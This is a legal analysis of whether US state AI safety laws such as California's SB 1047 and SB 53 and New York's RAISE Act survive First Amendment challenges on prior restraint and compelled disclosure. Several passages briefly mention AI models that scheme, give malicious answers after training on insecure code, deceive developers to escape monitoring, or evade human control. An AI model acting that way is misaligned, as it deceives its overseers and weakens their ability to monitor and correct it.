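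A licensing rule needs fewer safeguards if it has nothing to do with the content of speech. Chicago required permits for park events of more than 50 people, and in 2002 the Supreme Court upheld the rule against a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana. Mark and Scher conclude that such permits don't need the safeguards at all. Their conclusion goes slightly too far, because the Court still expected clear standards and access to a court.

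They argue that many AI safety tests could qualify as content-neutral because they check for dangerous conduct, such as scheming or power-seeking. They contrast this with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which asked users to change the subject when they brought up the Tiananmen Square protests. That is censorship in the ordinary sense, whereas testing for bioweapons capability has a different purpose.

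Mark and Scher also give two good objections to their own argument. First, language models mostly produce text, so a test of what a model does is often a test of what it writes. Second, safety training can change a model in unexpected ways. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, and some then gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations. Training a model to pass a government test might similarly change what it says about politics.

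Mark and Scher concede that a rule on bioweapons instructions would probably be content-based and so face strict scrutiny. They think it could survive if the tests targeted specific dangers, and suggest starting from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks. They also cite *Holder*, the case on teaching terrorist groups, in which the government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack. On their reading, a state could defend an approval law by pointing to a future danger, but would have to show an immediate one to stop a publication outright.

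But *Freedman* does not fully support this use. Maryland could censor obscene films because obscenity has no First Amendment protection, and the safeguards existed to stop censors from suppressing protected films by mistake. A fair procedure does not let the state block speech it could not otherwise punish. Even if instructions for a bioweapon were unprotected, refusing to license a general-purpose model would also block its recipes, translations and essays.

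The burden of proof is another difficulty. Mark and Scher describe an approval system in which companies must show that their models are safe, as drug companies do for new medicines, but their fourth safeguard requires the government to justify a refusal. A law could reconcile the two by making the developer submit its test results and then requiring the regulator to prove in court that the model was too dangerous, though that would be quite unlike drug approval. The Dallas case might help the state, because three of the justices did not require the city to go to court or carry the burden when the city was licensing businesses rather than judging particular films.

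Deciding quickly may be just as hard. In a 1971 case on imported obscene pictures, the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to start court proceedings and the trial court 60 days to finish them. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities could take longer, particularly if the regulator wanted to repeat the company's experiments.

Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would raise these problems directly. It would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced AI model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

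### Why classifying research is harder to defend

Mark and Scher compare classifying AI research to the Atomic Energy Act's treatment of nuclear weapons information, some of which is secret from the moment someone discovers it. They expect courts to apply the Pentagon Papers standard to a similar law on AI, and doubt that the government could easily meet it.

One reason is that research papers are plainly speech. A model developer must first persuade the court that weights or outputs are protected, while a scientist who wants to publish a training method can rely on a long tradition of academic freedom. Another reason is that the evidence of danger is weaker. When the government went to court over the hydrogen bomb article, everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI's destructive power had not been comparably demonstrated. They also found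 no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

Courts also have few rulings to guide them. The government seldom prosecutes people for leaking nuclear secrets, partly because a public trial might reveal more of them. When it does prosecute, it usually relies on the Espionage Act.

Approval and classification differ less than Mark and Scher suggest. Refusing a licence keeps a model from the public as completely as an order not to publish does, and a law could require approval for research papers too. Mark and Scher's conclusion still seems right, mainly because a paper exists to explain an idea to other people, so a ban on publishing it is hard to treat as a limit on what a machine does.

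### Restraints before release in each text

None of the state laws or bills required an official to approve a model before release. The table separates the bans on risky releases from the statements developers had to make.

| Text | Government licence | Statement by the developer | Ban on risky release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed by the Senate | None | Certificate before training to claim the exemption; otherwise after release | Yes, and on risky training |
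| SB 1047 as vetoed | None | Compliance statement within 30 days after release | Yes |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | None | Published safety protocol | Yes |
| SB 53 | None | Transparency report by the time of release | No |
| RAISE Act, final | None | Transparency report and ownership statement before release | No |

**SB 1047 as passed by the Senate** comes closest to what the Chamber of Progress described, because it restrained the creation of models as well as their release. But the developer decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The bill's list of the division's powers gave it no authority to reject a certificate, though Salib and colleagues imagined California rejecting every one unread. The Attorney General would have had to sue and persuade a judge that the developer's claim to an exemption was unreasonable.

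In June 2024, the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed requiring an auditor's certificate before release, which came closer to a licence. The state would have made the certificate compulsory, even though a private firm would have issued it, so a court might well have required the *Freedman* safeguards.

The vetoed version of SB 1047 dropped that condition and the ban on risky training. It kept the ban on risky releases and made audits an annual check on compliance. Mark and Scher's definition of a classic prior restraint includes statutory prohibitions, so the release ban could qualify. Under the narrower description in *Alexander*, it was an ordinary ban with penalties afterwards.

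The bill's enforcement section complicates this answer. The June version allowed an injunction only after certain harms or during an imminent threat to public safety, but the final text listed injunctions among the remedies for any violation. If an employee had told the Attorney General a week before launch that a model had failed its bioweapons tests, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to forbid the release. Such an order would have looked much more like the one the government sought against the *New York Times*.

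If the court regarded the model as speech and the danger as coming from its content, the state might have had to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm, a far higher standard than the bill's "unreasonable risk". California could have cited *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), in which the state's Supreme Court refused to treat an order against posting DVD decryption code as a prior restraint, because the order protected trade secrets and was not aimed at any message. SB 1047 did not require a licence, but it could have led to a genuine prior restraint in a particular case.

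**The June 2025 RAISE Act** had a similar ban. Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law* (2025) called it an "absolute prohibition" on deploying high-risk models, but it applied only while a model posed an unreasonable risk. Once the developer had reduced that risk, it could release the model without the state's permission. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compared it to requiring a safety plan before someone opens a daycare centre. A daycare centre typically also needs a licence, which the RAISE Act did not require of AI developers.

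Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act bans the release of a model because of its risk. Both require a transparency report by the time of release, so a company that has not finished its report has to wait. But the company writes the report and posts it on its own website, and the release does not depend on an official reviewing it. The requirement therefore raises a question of compelled speech more than one of prior restraint.

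New York's ownership statement is the closest thing to a licence in either law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a large developer must renew it every two years, or when its ownership changes, and a privately held company must also name anyone who held 5 percent or more in the past five years. A challenger could cite *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), where the Supreme Court struck down a permit requirement for door-to-door canvassers even though the village issued permits free and almost automatically. The Court was largely concerned with the burden on religious and political speakers, some of whom wanted to stay anonymous. A company with more than $500 million in revenue would struggle to claim the same injury from filing its address and a list of owners.

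The fee probably adds little to the challenge. In 1941 the Supreme Court let New Hampshire charge for parade permits to cover the cost of administering and policing the parades, and New York's fee also pays for regulation. New York can impose the daily fine for failing to file a statement only after notice and a hearing, so the filing requirement is at most a weak restraint on release.

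## Which test applies to required disclosures

The likeliest free speech challenge to SB 53 or the final RAISE Act concerns compelled speech. A court would have two questions to settle, in this order:

1. Is the required statement commercial speech? If not, the state normally faces strict scrutiny, because telling a company what to say is a rule about content.
2. If the statement is commercial speech, does the lenient Zauderer test apply, or the stricter Central Hudson test?

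Until recently, courts had little difficulty with either question. They usually treated a business's duty to disclose facts as commercial, applied Zauderer, and upheld most disclosure laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argue that both answers are now unsettled. The cases that unsettled them all concern rules made by California or one of its cities.

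### NIFLA and the clinic notices

The uncertainty over which test applies began with the Supreme Court's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California required notices from crisis pregnancy centres, mostly Christian organisations that try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, and give a phone number. Unlicensed centres had to state, on site and in their advertising, that they had no medical licence and no licensed medical provider. The Court held, by five votes to four, that both notices probably violated the First Amendment.

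The Court refused to apply Zauderer to the licensed clinics' notice because it described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because one of those services was abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court added that the notice would have failed even intermediate scrutiny, because most of California's nearly 1,000 community clinics did not have to display it and the state could have advertised its programmes itself.

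The notice for unlicensed centres is a harder precedent for disclosure laws to overcome, because it stated a plain fact about the centre's own service. The Court did not decide whether Zauderer applied, since the notice would have failed that test anyway. California had to prove that the notice addressed a real harm rather than a hypothetical one, but its lawyer had denied that the law rested on women mistaking what the centres were. The state also dictated the notice's wording, in as many as 13 languages in some counties. The requirement applied to a centre that offered pregnancy tests but not to one across the street that offered contraceptives.

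The majority added that it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible", or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. That left lower courts to work out whether "uncontroversial" means free of political controversy or free of any serious dispute, including a scientific one.

### Warnings about phones, weedkiller and food

The Ninth Circuit's *CTIA* (2019) took the narrower, political meaning. Berkeley required phone shops to tell customers, in a three-sentence notice, that phones must meet federal guidelines on exposure to radio-frequency radiation, that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more than the guidelines allow, and that the manual describes safe use. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, objected that nobody had proved the radiation dangerous.

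The judges accepted that the evidence before them did not prove any danger, but considered this irrelevant. Federal regulators had set their limit at about one-fiftieth of the level at which laboratory animals showed ill effects, and they already required manufacturers to put the same information in phone manuals. The judges found each sentence of Berkeley's notice true. Shops could also add their own comments.

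The Ninth Circuit said a factual statement does not become controversial just because someone can connect it with a controversial issue. The abortion notice was different because it took sides in a heated political dispute and made clinics contradict their own mission. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented in part, arguing that Berkeley was making shops say something false and misleading about their own products.

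Later cases on cancer warnings used the broader meaning. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals the state lists as causing cancer. In 2015 an international cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic", although there was no scientific consensus on this, according to Justia's case summary, *NAWG, et al v. Rob Bonta, et al* (2023). Wheat growers and other businesses sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for them in 2023, with one judge dissenting.

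California's glyphosate warning did not qualify for Zauderer and also failed intermediate scrutiny. *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the warning, quotes the court calling it a "controversial, fiercely contested message". The court also thought California had less burdensome ways to spread its view. *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, quotes another of the court's reasons, that warning people of a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body" does not directly advance the state's interest in their health.

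Courts also blocked warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in certain foods. The Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction in 2022, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued a permanent one in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025). The trial court acknowledged that acrylamide is a "probable" or "likely" human carcinogen, but scientific studies were divided, according to *New Federal Court Decision Holds Proposition 65 Warnings Are Not Required*, an alert from the law firm King & Spalding. The same trial court had suspended warnings about titanium dioxide in June 2024.

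Scientists had not established that the product was dangerous in any of these cases, yet Berkeley won and California lost. The best explanation is that Berkeley's notice accurately described a federal agency's guidelines, whether or not phones harm anyone, while the Proposition 65 warnings told customers about a cancer risk that the sellers disputed. By analogy, a label stating that an AI model could cause mass casualties would resemble the glyphosate warning. A statement that the model had exceeded a given score on a named test would be closer to Berkeley's notice.

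### Reports on risks to children and on content moderation

The warning cases depended on the second question, because a notice to someone buying a phone is fairly clearly commercial speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit decided two cases on the first question. These matter more to AI developers because the laws at issue required companies to write long reports in their own words. The same three judges heard both cases on the same day, and Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions, so they are weaker evidence of a trend than two independent rulings would be. They still bind federal trial courts in California.

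Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. In close cases they consider three factors from *Bolger*, a 1983 case about mailed advertisements for contraceptives: whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The Ninth Circuit has also treated contract negotiations and retail product warnings as commercial, because they communicate the terms of an actual or possible deal.

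The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law on online services that children are likely to use. Before launching such a service, a company had to report on whether its design could harm children, including by exposing them to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", and plan how to reduce any risks it found. California argued that the First Amendment was not a serious obstacle because the reports were confidential and incidental to protecting children's data. The judges rejected both arguments, saying that the requirement's main effect was to make companies speak and that the Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment to information that goes only to the government.

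The judges then held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they required opinions on a controversial subject unconnected with any sale. In California's own example, a student who researches eating disorders for a school project may afterwards see more material about them. To assess that risk, a company must decide which of that material is harmful. Since the law also made companies act on their conclusions, the judges thought it turned them into censors for the state. The report requirement probably failed strict scrutiny, partly because California could have encouraged voluntary content filters instead. When the case later returned to the same Ninth Circuit judges, they noted that the requirement "remains enjoined".

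Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who had filed a brief in the case, predicted that the ruling would help to invalidate other laws requiring risk assessments, including laws on AI (Goldman 2024, *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*). The opinion only partly supports that prediction. The judges wrote that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk "might not create a problem". They contrasted the reports at issue with a California privacy rule that requires large companies to count the requests they receive to delete personal data. They also left open whether the state could require reports limited to design features that keep children online, or to the collection of sensitive data.

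The Ninth Circuit decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) three weeks later. The case concerned AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year. They had to disclose whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each. A company with no definition could report that it had none.

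The trial judge had applied Zauderer, reasoning that companies would only be describing their existing policies. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It accepted that a platform's terms of service may be commercial speech, but held that the platform's "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind". When California called the law a transparency measure, the judges asked, "transparency into what?" They feared that if anything relevant to customers counted as commercial speech, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations.

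California made the Ninth Circuit's decision easier by not disputing that the reports were content-based and not trying to show that the law could survive strict scrutiny. The court did not decide whether the state could require platforms to disclose their terms of service and describe how they enforce them if the requirement did not refer to the six categories. It distinguished rulings from the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which had applied Zauderer to Texas and Florida rules on disclosing moderation practices, because those rules did not single out controversial topics.

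Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, points to *Volokh v. James*, in which a trial court in New York had already applied strict scrutiny to a state law on social media companies' policies. That law concerned hateful posts, so it too required companies to address a politically charged subject.

### Three views of how far Zauderer reaches

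If a court accepts that a disclosure is commercial speech, the state will want it to use the Zauderer test. Judges and commentators disagree about when that test applies.

The view most favorable to disclosure laws treats *Zauderer* as the general rule for factual commercial disclosures and keeps *Central Hudson* for laws that restrict commercial speech. On this view, the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because it informs customers, so a seller has little claim to withhold facts from them. In *CTIA*, the Ninth Circuit held that protecting public health and safety is a sufficient aim, even if the disclosure isn't meant to prevent deception. It cited other appeals courts that had upheld disclosures for purposes besides preventing deception: the Second Circuit for labels on products containing mercury, the D.C. Circuit for country-of-origin labels on meat, and the Sixth Circuit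 for health warnings on cigarettes.

On this view, a law requiring disclosure of facts about an AI model would need only a reasonable connection to a substantial interest such as public safety. The state could still lose if it required too much. San Francisco's mandatory warning about sugary drinks failed in court in 2019 because it had to fill a fifth of each advertisement.

Other courts begin with Central Hudson and treat Zauderer as an exception for statements that are factual and uncontroversial. The two views overlap, and the Ninth Circuit has used the language of both. It called Zauderer an exception in *X Corp.* and even in *CTIA*. The difference matters most when a disclosure is contested, because if Zauderer is only an exception, a disclosure that doesn't qualify for it can still survive Central Hudson. The glyphosate warning failed both tests. Sokhansanj and Arnold add that some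 judges skip Zauderer and uphold a law under the harder test.

The trial judge in xAI's challenge to AB 2013 applied Central Hudson, partly because the case had so little to do with misleading advertising. Under that test, a state defending an AI law would need evidence that the disclosure makes people safer and an explanation of why a shorter disclosure would not be enough.

On the narrowest view, Zauderer applies only to disclosures that prevent deception. CTIA argued for this view in the Berkeley case, and Sokhansanj and Arnold attribute it to some judges and to businesses that challenge disclosure laws. A post for AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, takes a similar view. It argues that Zauderer, which concerned an Ohio lawyer's advertisement, "involved a radically different factual scenario", and it suggests that Justice Clarence Thomas would welcome a refusal to extend the test to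 content moderation reports.

Supporters of this view can point out that the Supreme Court has never upheld a disclosure under Zauderer outside that setting. The D.C. Circuit answered, and the Ninth Circuit agreed, that the Court mentioned deception because the advertisements before it were deceptive, but that its reasoning about the value of information to customers was broader. *NIFLA* also gives the broader view some support, because a warning about cigarettes or mercury need not correct anything the seller has claimed. The justices could have settled the matter in the Berkeley case, but they declined to hear it on 9 December 2019 (SCOTUSblog, *CTIA*, 2019), and such a refusal sets no precedent.

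If the Supreme Court limited Zauderer to disclosures that prevent deception, the lenient test would no longer apply to most AI safety disclosures, because they are meant to protect the public from catastrophes rather than customers from misleading advertisements. The state could still rely on the test to require disclosures from a company that advertised its model as safe and left out test results that showed otherwise. For now, trial judges in California and New York cannot adopt the narrow view, because the Ninth and Second Circuits have rejected it.

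### Facts about a product and judgements of harm

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that a simpler distinction may explain many of the results. Courts seem comfortable with disclosures that tell people how a product works, but warier of those that suggest the product is harmful, adopt the government's own judgement or undercut the company's message. Sokhansanj and Arnold offer this as a pattern rather than a rule of law.

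| Required statement | What kind of statement it is | Did the government win? | Does the result fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State programmes, including abortion (*NIFLA*) | Facts that undercut the clinic's message | No | Yes |
| Centre has no medical licence (*NIFLA*) | Fact about the service | No | No |
| Phone radiation guidelines (*CTIA*) | Facts that hint at harm | Yes | Partly |
| Glyphosate and acrylamide cause cancer | Contested judgement of harm | No | Yes |
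| Cigarettes damage health | Settled judgement of harm | Yes | No |
| Country of origin of meat | Fact about the product | Yes | Yes |
| How a platform defines hate speech (*X Corp.*) | Company's policy, in the state's categories | No | Partly |
| Whether a service could harm children (*NetChoice*) | Company's own judgement of harm | No | Partly |

Courts have accepted warnings that a product is harmful, as with cigarettes, but they object when the harm is in dispute. That is why *NIFLA*'s protection for long-accepted warnings covers tobacco but not glyphosate. This makes it harder for a state to require AI companies to announce a disputed danger in the state's words.

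The notice for unlicensed centres was true and concerned the centre's own service, but California still lost because it had no evidence that anyone needed the information and had prescribed the notice in too much detail. To defend even a factual disclosure requirement, a legislature needs a record showing what goes wrong when companies stay silent.

In the two 2024 cases, the company would have supplied the judgement, not the government. Sokhansanj and Arnold allow for this by advising legislators to seek facts rather than judgements and to avoid making companies adopt the state's framing of a contested issue. With that addition, their reading covers both cases and also explains why the court in *X Corp.* suspended the duty to report how many posts a platform had flagged. The numbers were facts, but a company could produce them only by sorting posts into the state's categories.

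Another explanation fits these two cases at least as well. Both laws made companies take a position on what other people should be allowed to say or read. In *NetChoice*, the judges objected to a duty to report the risk of children seeing "disfavored speech online", which they contrasted with other risks that might be acceptable to report. If this was decisive, a state has more room to ask for judgements about theft, explosions or disease than Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice implies.

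One of Sokhansanj and Arnold's own examples of disclosures to which courts have applied Zauderer supports that possibility. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, required companies to give their reasons for buying back their own shares. The Fifth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to the rule in 2023, although it later struck the rule down on other grounds. A company's reasons for a financial decision are a matter of judgement, but the court still treated them as factual and uncontroversial. In *X Corp.*, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit treated a platform's reasons for its policies as fully protected speech. If California asked an AI company to explain a safety decision, the company would cite *X Corp.*, and the state would reply that the explanation is more like the reasons for a share buyback than a definition of hate speech.

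## How the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fare under those tests

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require largely the same documents, because New York copied most of California's text. A court would still look at each duty separately. The cases on clinic notices, phone warnings and social media reports suggest that it would ask whether the company has to state a fact or an opinion, whether the statement concerns a product on sale, whether it goes to the public or only to a regulator, and whether the company can choose its own terms.

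Sokhansanj and Arnold discuss AI disclosure laws in general, and the law firm Akerman wrote in June 2026 about a similar Illinois bill, SB 315. Neither analysis goes through the duties one by one, so the answers in the table and the unattributed arguments after it are inferences from the statutes and the cases.

| Duty | Fact or opinion? | About a product on sale? | Who receives it? | Who chooses the terms? |
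|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Facts about company practice, mixed with judgements of danger | Partly, since it also covers internal use | The public | The developer, under ten headings set by the state |
| Basic facts in the transparency report | Fact | Usually | The public | The state |
| Summaries of risk assessments | Test results and opinions | Usually | The public | The developer chooses the tests; the state defines the risk |
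| Summaries of internal-use risk | Test results and opinions | No | The regulator | The developer chooses the tests; the state defines the risk |
| Incident reports | Mostly fact | Sometimes | The regulator | The state |
| Ban on false statements about risk | Restricts both | Sometimes | Anyone | The developer, which may also stay silent |
| New York's ownership statement | Fact | No | The regulator | The state |

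### The safety framework

As enacted, SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how the company "approaches" ten subjects (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The state's best argument is that it chooses the topics a company must cover but not what the company says about them. A company that reports how it protects its model weights is describing its own practice, not endorsing a view. Akerman makes this argument about the documents required in Illinois, calling them "descriptions of internal processes and external events, not ideological positions". It concludes that a court could apply the Zauderer test.

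A challenger would concentrate on the headings that make a company decide what is dangerous. For example, SB 53 requires a company to explain how it sets thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Executives who think the risk is overblown would still have to write about managing it. AB 587, the social media law in *X Corp.*, let a platform report that it had no definition of hate speech, and the Ninth Circuit still suspended the reporting requirement. SB 53 gives a large developer less room to opt out, because the developer must have a framework and follow it.

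A challenger could compare the duty to follow the framework with the law in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, where the judges objected that companies had to act on their own conclusions about harmful content. AI developers often reduce risk by training a model to refuse certain questions about biology, so the challenger could say that California has again made companies assess speech and then suppress it. California could reply that SB 53 lets the company choose its mitigations. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form elsewhere, so the company has no duty to block textbook material.

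### Terms of service or opinions about harm?

*X Corp.* left open whether a state may require a platform to disclose its terms of service, but fully protected the platform's reasons for its policies. A safety framework can contain both rules and reasons. Suppose a company writes that it restricts access to any model that helps novices complete 40 percent of the steps in a pathogen test. That sentence describes a rule. If the company adds that the danger becomes unacceptable at 40 percent, it is giving an opinion. SB 53's wording probably requires only the rule. New York's version requires the company to describe its approach "in detail", which might make it harder to leave the opinion out.

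Limiting the framework to rules would not be enough to distinguish *X Corp.*, because AB 587 also required companies to disclose their rules. The judges were concerned that defining hate speech means taking a position in a political argument about what other people may say. Setting a threshold for help with pathogens does not obviously do that. Akerman draws the same contrast and adds that no one seems to dispute that it is important to have a policy to mitigate catastrophic risks.

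That is a good point about politics but a weaker one about science, because people can agree that companies should have a policy while disagreeing about how likely the catastrophe is. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found a similar pattern among governments, whose approaches were converging in outline while they still disagreed on key definitions and scope. Scientific doubt helped defeat the glyphosate warning, which told customers that a product might cause cancer. A framework instead tells them what the company will do if its tests find a danger, which can be true even if the danger never appears.

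The comparison with terms of service is weaker because those terms count as commercial speech as part of a deal with the user, and nobody agrees to a safety framework when opening an account. A developer could argue that the framework addresses lawmakers and the public on policy. California would answer that a hospital or bank choosing a model has good reason to care how its developer tests for dangerous behaviour. In xAI's case, the trial judge accepted a similar argument that summaries of training data help people compare models.

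The framework looks closer to terms of service than to the reports in *X Corp.*, especially where it covers cybersecurity, outside assessors and internal governance. The part most open to challenge covers models that evade human control. California's own committee staff called that risk scientifically unsettled, and the framework must address it even for models that the company uses only internally. Because SB 53 is severable, a court could strike down that part and leave the rest.

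SB 53 also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish "a justification for that modification". This duty to state reasons is hard to reconcile with *X Corp.* California's best precedent is the Fifth Circuit's ruling on share buybacks. A company could perhaps comply with a bland sentence about improved testing methods, which would keep the burden small but make it harder for the state to explain what the duty achieves.

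### Transparency reports

The basic facts in a transparency report, such as "the languages supported by the frontier model", should easily pass the Zauderer test because they are true, uncontroversial and useful to a customer.

The main uncertainty is about models that developers give away. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, whether or not anyone pays. A non-profit that publishes weights for free could therefore argue that its report is not commercial speech. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a small non-profit would first have to show that the state might enforce the duty against it in some other way. One possibility is California's general Unfair Competition Law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to use that law to enforce AB 2013, which has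 no penalty section.

Large developers must also publish summaries of their "assessments of catastrophic risks" and the results. Of all the public disclosures, these are the most like the child safety reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, because in both the company gives its own view of the harm its product might do. One of the risks SB 53 covers is "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, which does harm through what a model tells someone. If a court regards a model's outputs as speech, a developer assessing that risk is assessing speech.

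California could point out that the judges in *NetChoice v. Bonta* said reports on other kinds of risk might be acceptable. It could also argue that helping someone make a nerve agent is much further from lawful expression than showing a teenager material about eating disorders, and that much of the summary, such as test scores, can be as factual as Berkeley's phone notice.

The legislature said in its findings that it wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53 standardizes little, because each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. That freedom helps the state answer a compelled speech claim, since the company does not have to recite the state's opinion. It could hurt the state under *Central Hudson*, because the reports serve their purpose less well if customers cannot easily compare models tested in different ways. More detailed rules would make the reports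 easier to compare but would leave companies less choice over what to say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces.

The state has better evidence here than it had for the clinic notices in *NIFLA*. The legislature found that developers' voluntary reports were not all "consistent and sufficient". Ziosi adds that some risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented, because models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into external databases. The burden is also modest, because developers can put the information in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

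The summaries would therefore probably survive *Zauderer* and have a reasonable chance under *Central Hudson*. If a court followed *NetChoice v. Bonta* and applied strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why it could not collect the same information in confidence. Under SB 53, it already collects information about risks from internal use that way, so a challenger could cite this as a less restrictive alternative.

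### Reports to the state

A developer's incident report must include "a short and plain statement describing the critical safety incident" and the reasons it qualifies as one. The report is exempt from public records requests.

Most of what developers must report is factual. If someone steals a model's weights and a person is hurt as a result, the developer reports what happened, much as an employer reports an accident at work. There is more room for argument about one category, in which a model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Engineers may disagree about whether a model deceived anyone or made an error, but the company has to take a position.

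New York gives companies less time for that decision. Under the New York State Senate's amending text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can start when a company learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Both states let the company file an amended report later, which reduces the risk that it will be held to a mistaken first account.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* held that the First Amendment applies even to reports that only the government sees, so confidentiality is not a complete defence. Incident reports are also not obviously commercial speech, since they propose nothing to a customer. Applying those two points mechanically would lead to strict scrutiny and cast doubt on many ordinary government forms. Courts have usually avoided that result. In 1995, the Eighth Circuit rejected a lawyer's objection to a tax form that asked for the names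 of clients who had paid large sums in cash, partly because the lawyer did not have to spread any message to the public. A court would probably treat incident reports the same way.

The regular summaries of risk from internal use are harder to classify. They seem the least commercial of the risk disclosures, because they concern models that may never go on sale and contain the company's judgement of what might go wrong. But they are confidential, so they also interfere least with what a company says in public. California lets the developer set a reasonable schedule for them, while New York's regulator must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

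If strict scrutiny applied, the state would have a strong argument that less restrictive alternatives would not work. Customers and outside researchers cannot observe a model that never leaves the company, so market pressure is unlikely to make the company disclose the information. The challenger could reply that the state might send inspectors instead, though few companies would prefer inspections to disclosure.

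### False statements about risk

Both laws forbid a developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or its management of that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. These prohibitions restrict speech rather than compel it, so Zauderer does not apply.

The rule against misleading statements about frameworks is easy to defend because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and whether a company ran the tests it promised is a question of fact. If a company falsely tells business customers that outside experts examined its model, a state could probably punish it under ordinary consumer protection law.

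The rule about catastrophic risk covers more speech. If a large developer's chief executive wrote in a newspaper that fears of losing control of AI are science fiction, the Attorney General could sue over the article as a misleading statement by the company, even though it is part of a public debate rather than a sales pitch. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a state cannot assume that a statement loses First Amendment protection merely because it is false.

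The good-faith exception would protect the chief executive only if the statement was also "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but unreasonable statement could still break the law. Defamation law gives speakers more protection when public officials sue, because the officials must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked for a similar standard in SB 53, but lawmakers chose a weaker protection.

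Akerman notes that the Illinois bill does not define "expert-level assistance", "materially contribute" or "evading the control", and the California and New York laws use the same phrases. Akerman expects a vagueness challenge to be difficult because courts are more lenient with civil regulation. But courts are less lenient when a law limits speech, so vague terms would cause more trouble for the limits on misleading statements about catastrophic risk than for other duties. A company can't know whether such a statement is misleading until it knows what a catastrophic risk is.

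California could answer with an argument from securities law. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a company's stock offering documents is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong, but can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. If the same rule applied, the chief executive could dismiss the danger, but not while hiding test results that suggested it was real. A facial challenge would probably fail because the ban has many legitimate applications to claims about products. A challenge to the ban's use against a particular contribution to public debate would have a much better chance.

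### New York's additional disclosures

New York's ownership statement contains nothing resembling an opinion. The most sensitive part is the "list of all persons or entities" with a stake of 5 percent or more in a privately held developer. The regulator publishes a list of the companies that have filed but omits their contact details.

A challenger to the ownership statement might cite *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting the names of charities' major donors, even though the state had promised to keep them confidential. That ruling protected people who join together for a cause and might face harassment for it. Investors in an AI company have a weaker claim because they are mainly buying a share of its profits, so the ownership statement will probably survive.

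The provisions that leave details to the regulator could become more important. A filing must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may consider further publication requirements, including information after a critical safety incident. If the office ordered a company to publish its opinion of why an incident happened, that order would need its own First Amendment analysis. A company has no such requirement to challenge until the office adopts one.

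New York may also find its law easier to defend, because *X Corp.* does not bind judges there and the Second Circuit has already rejected the narrowest reading of *Zauderer*. A developer challenging the law would rely on the trial court's ruling in *Volokh v. James*, the case about hateful posts.

### "Ideological" standards and the securities comparison

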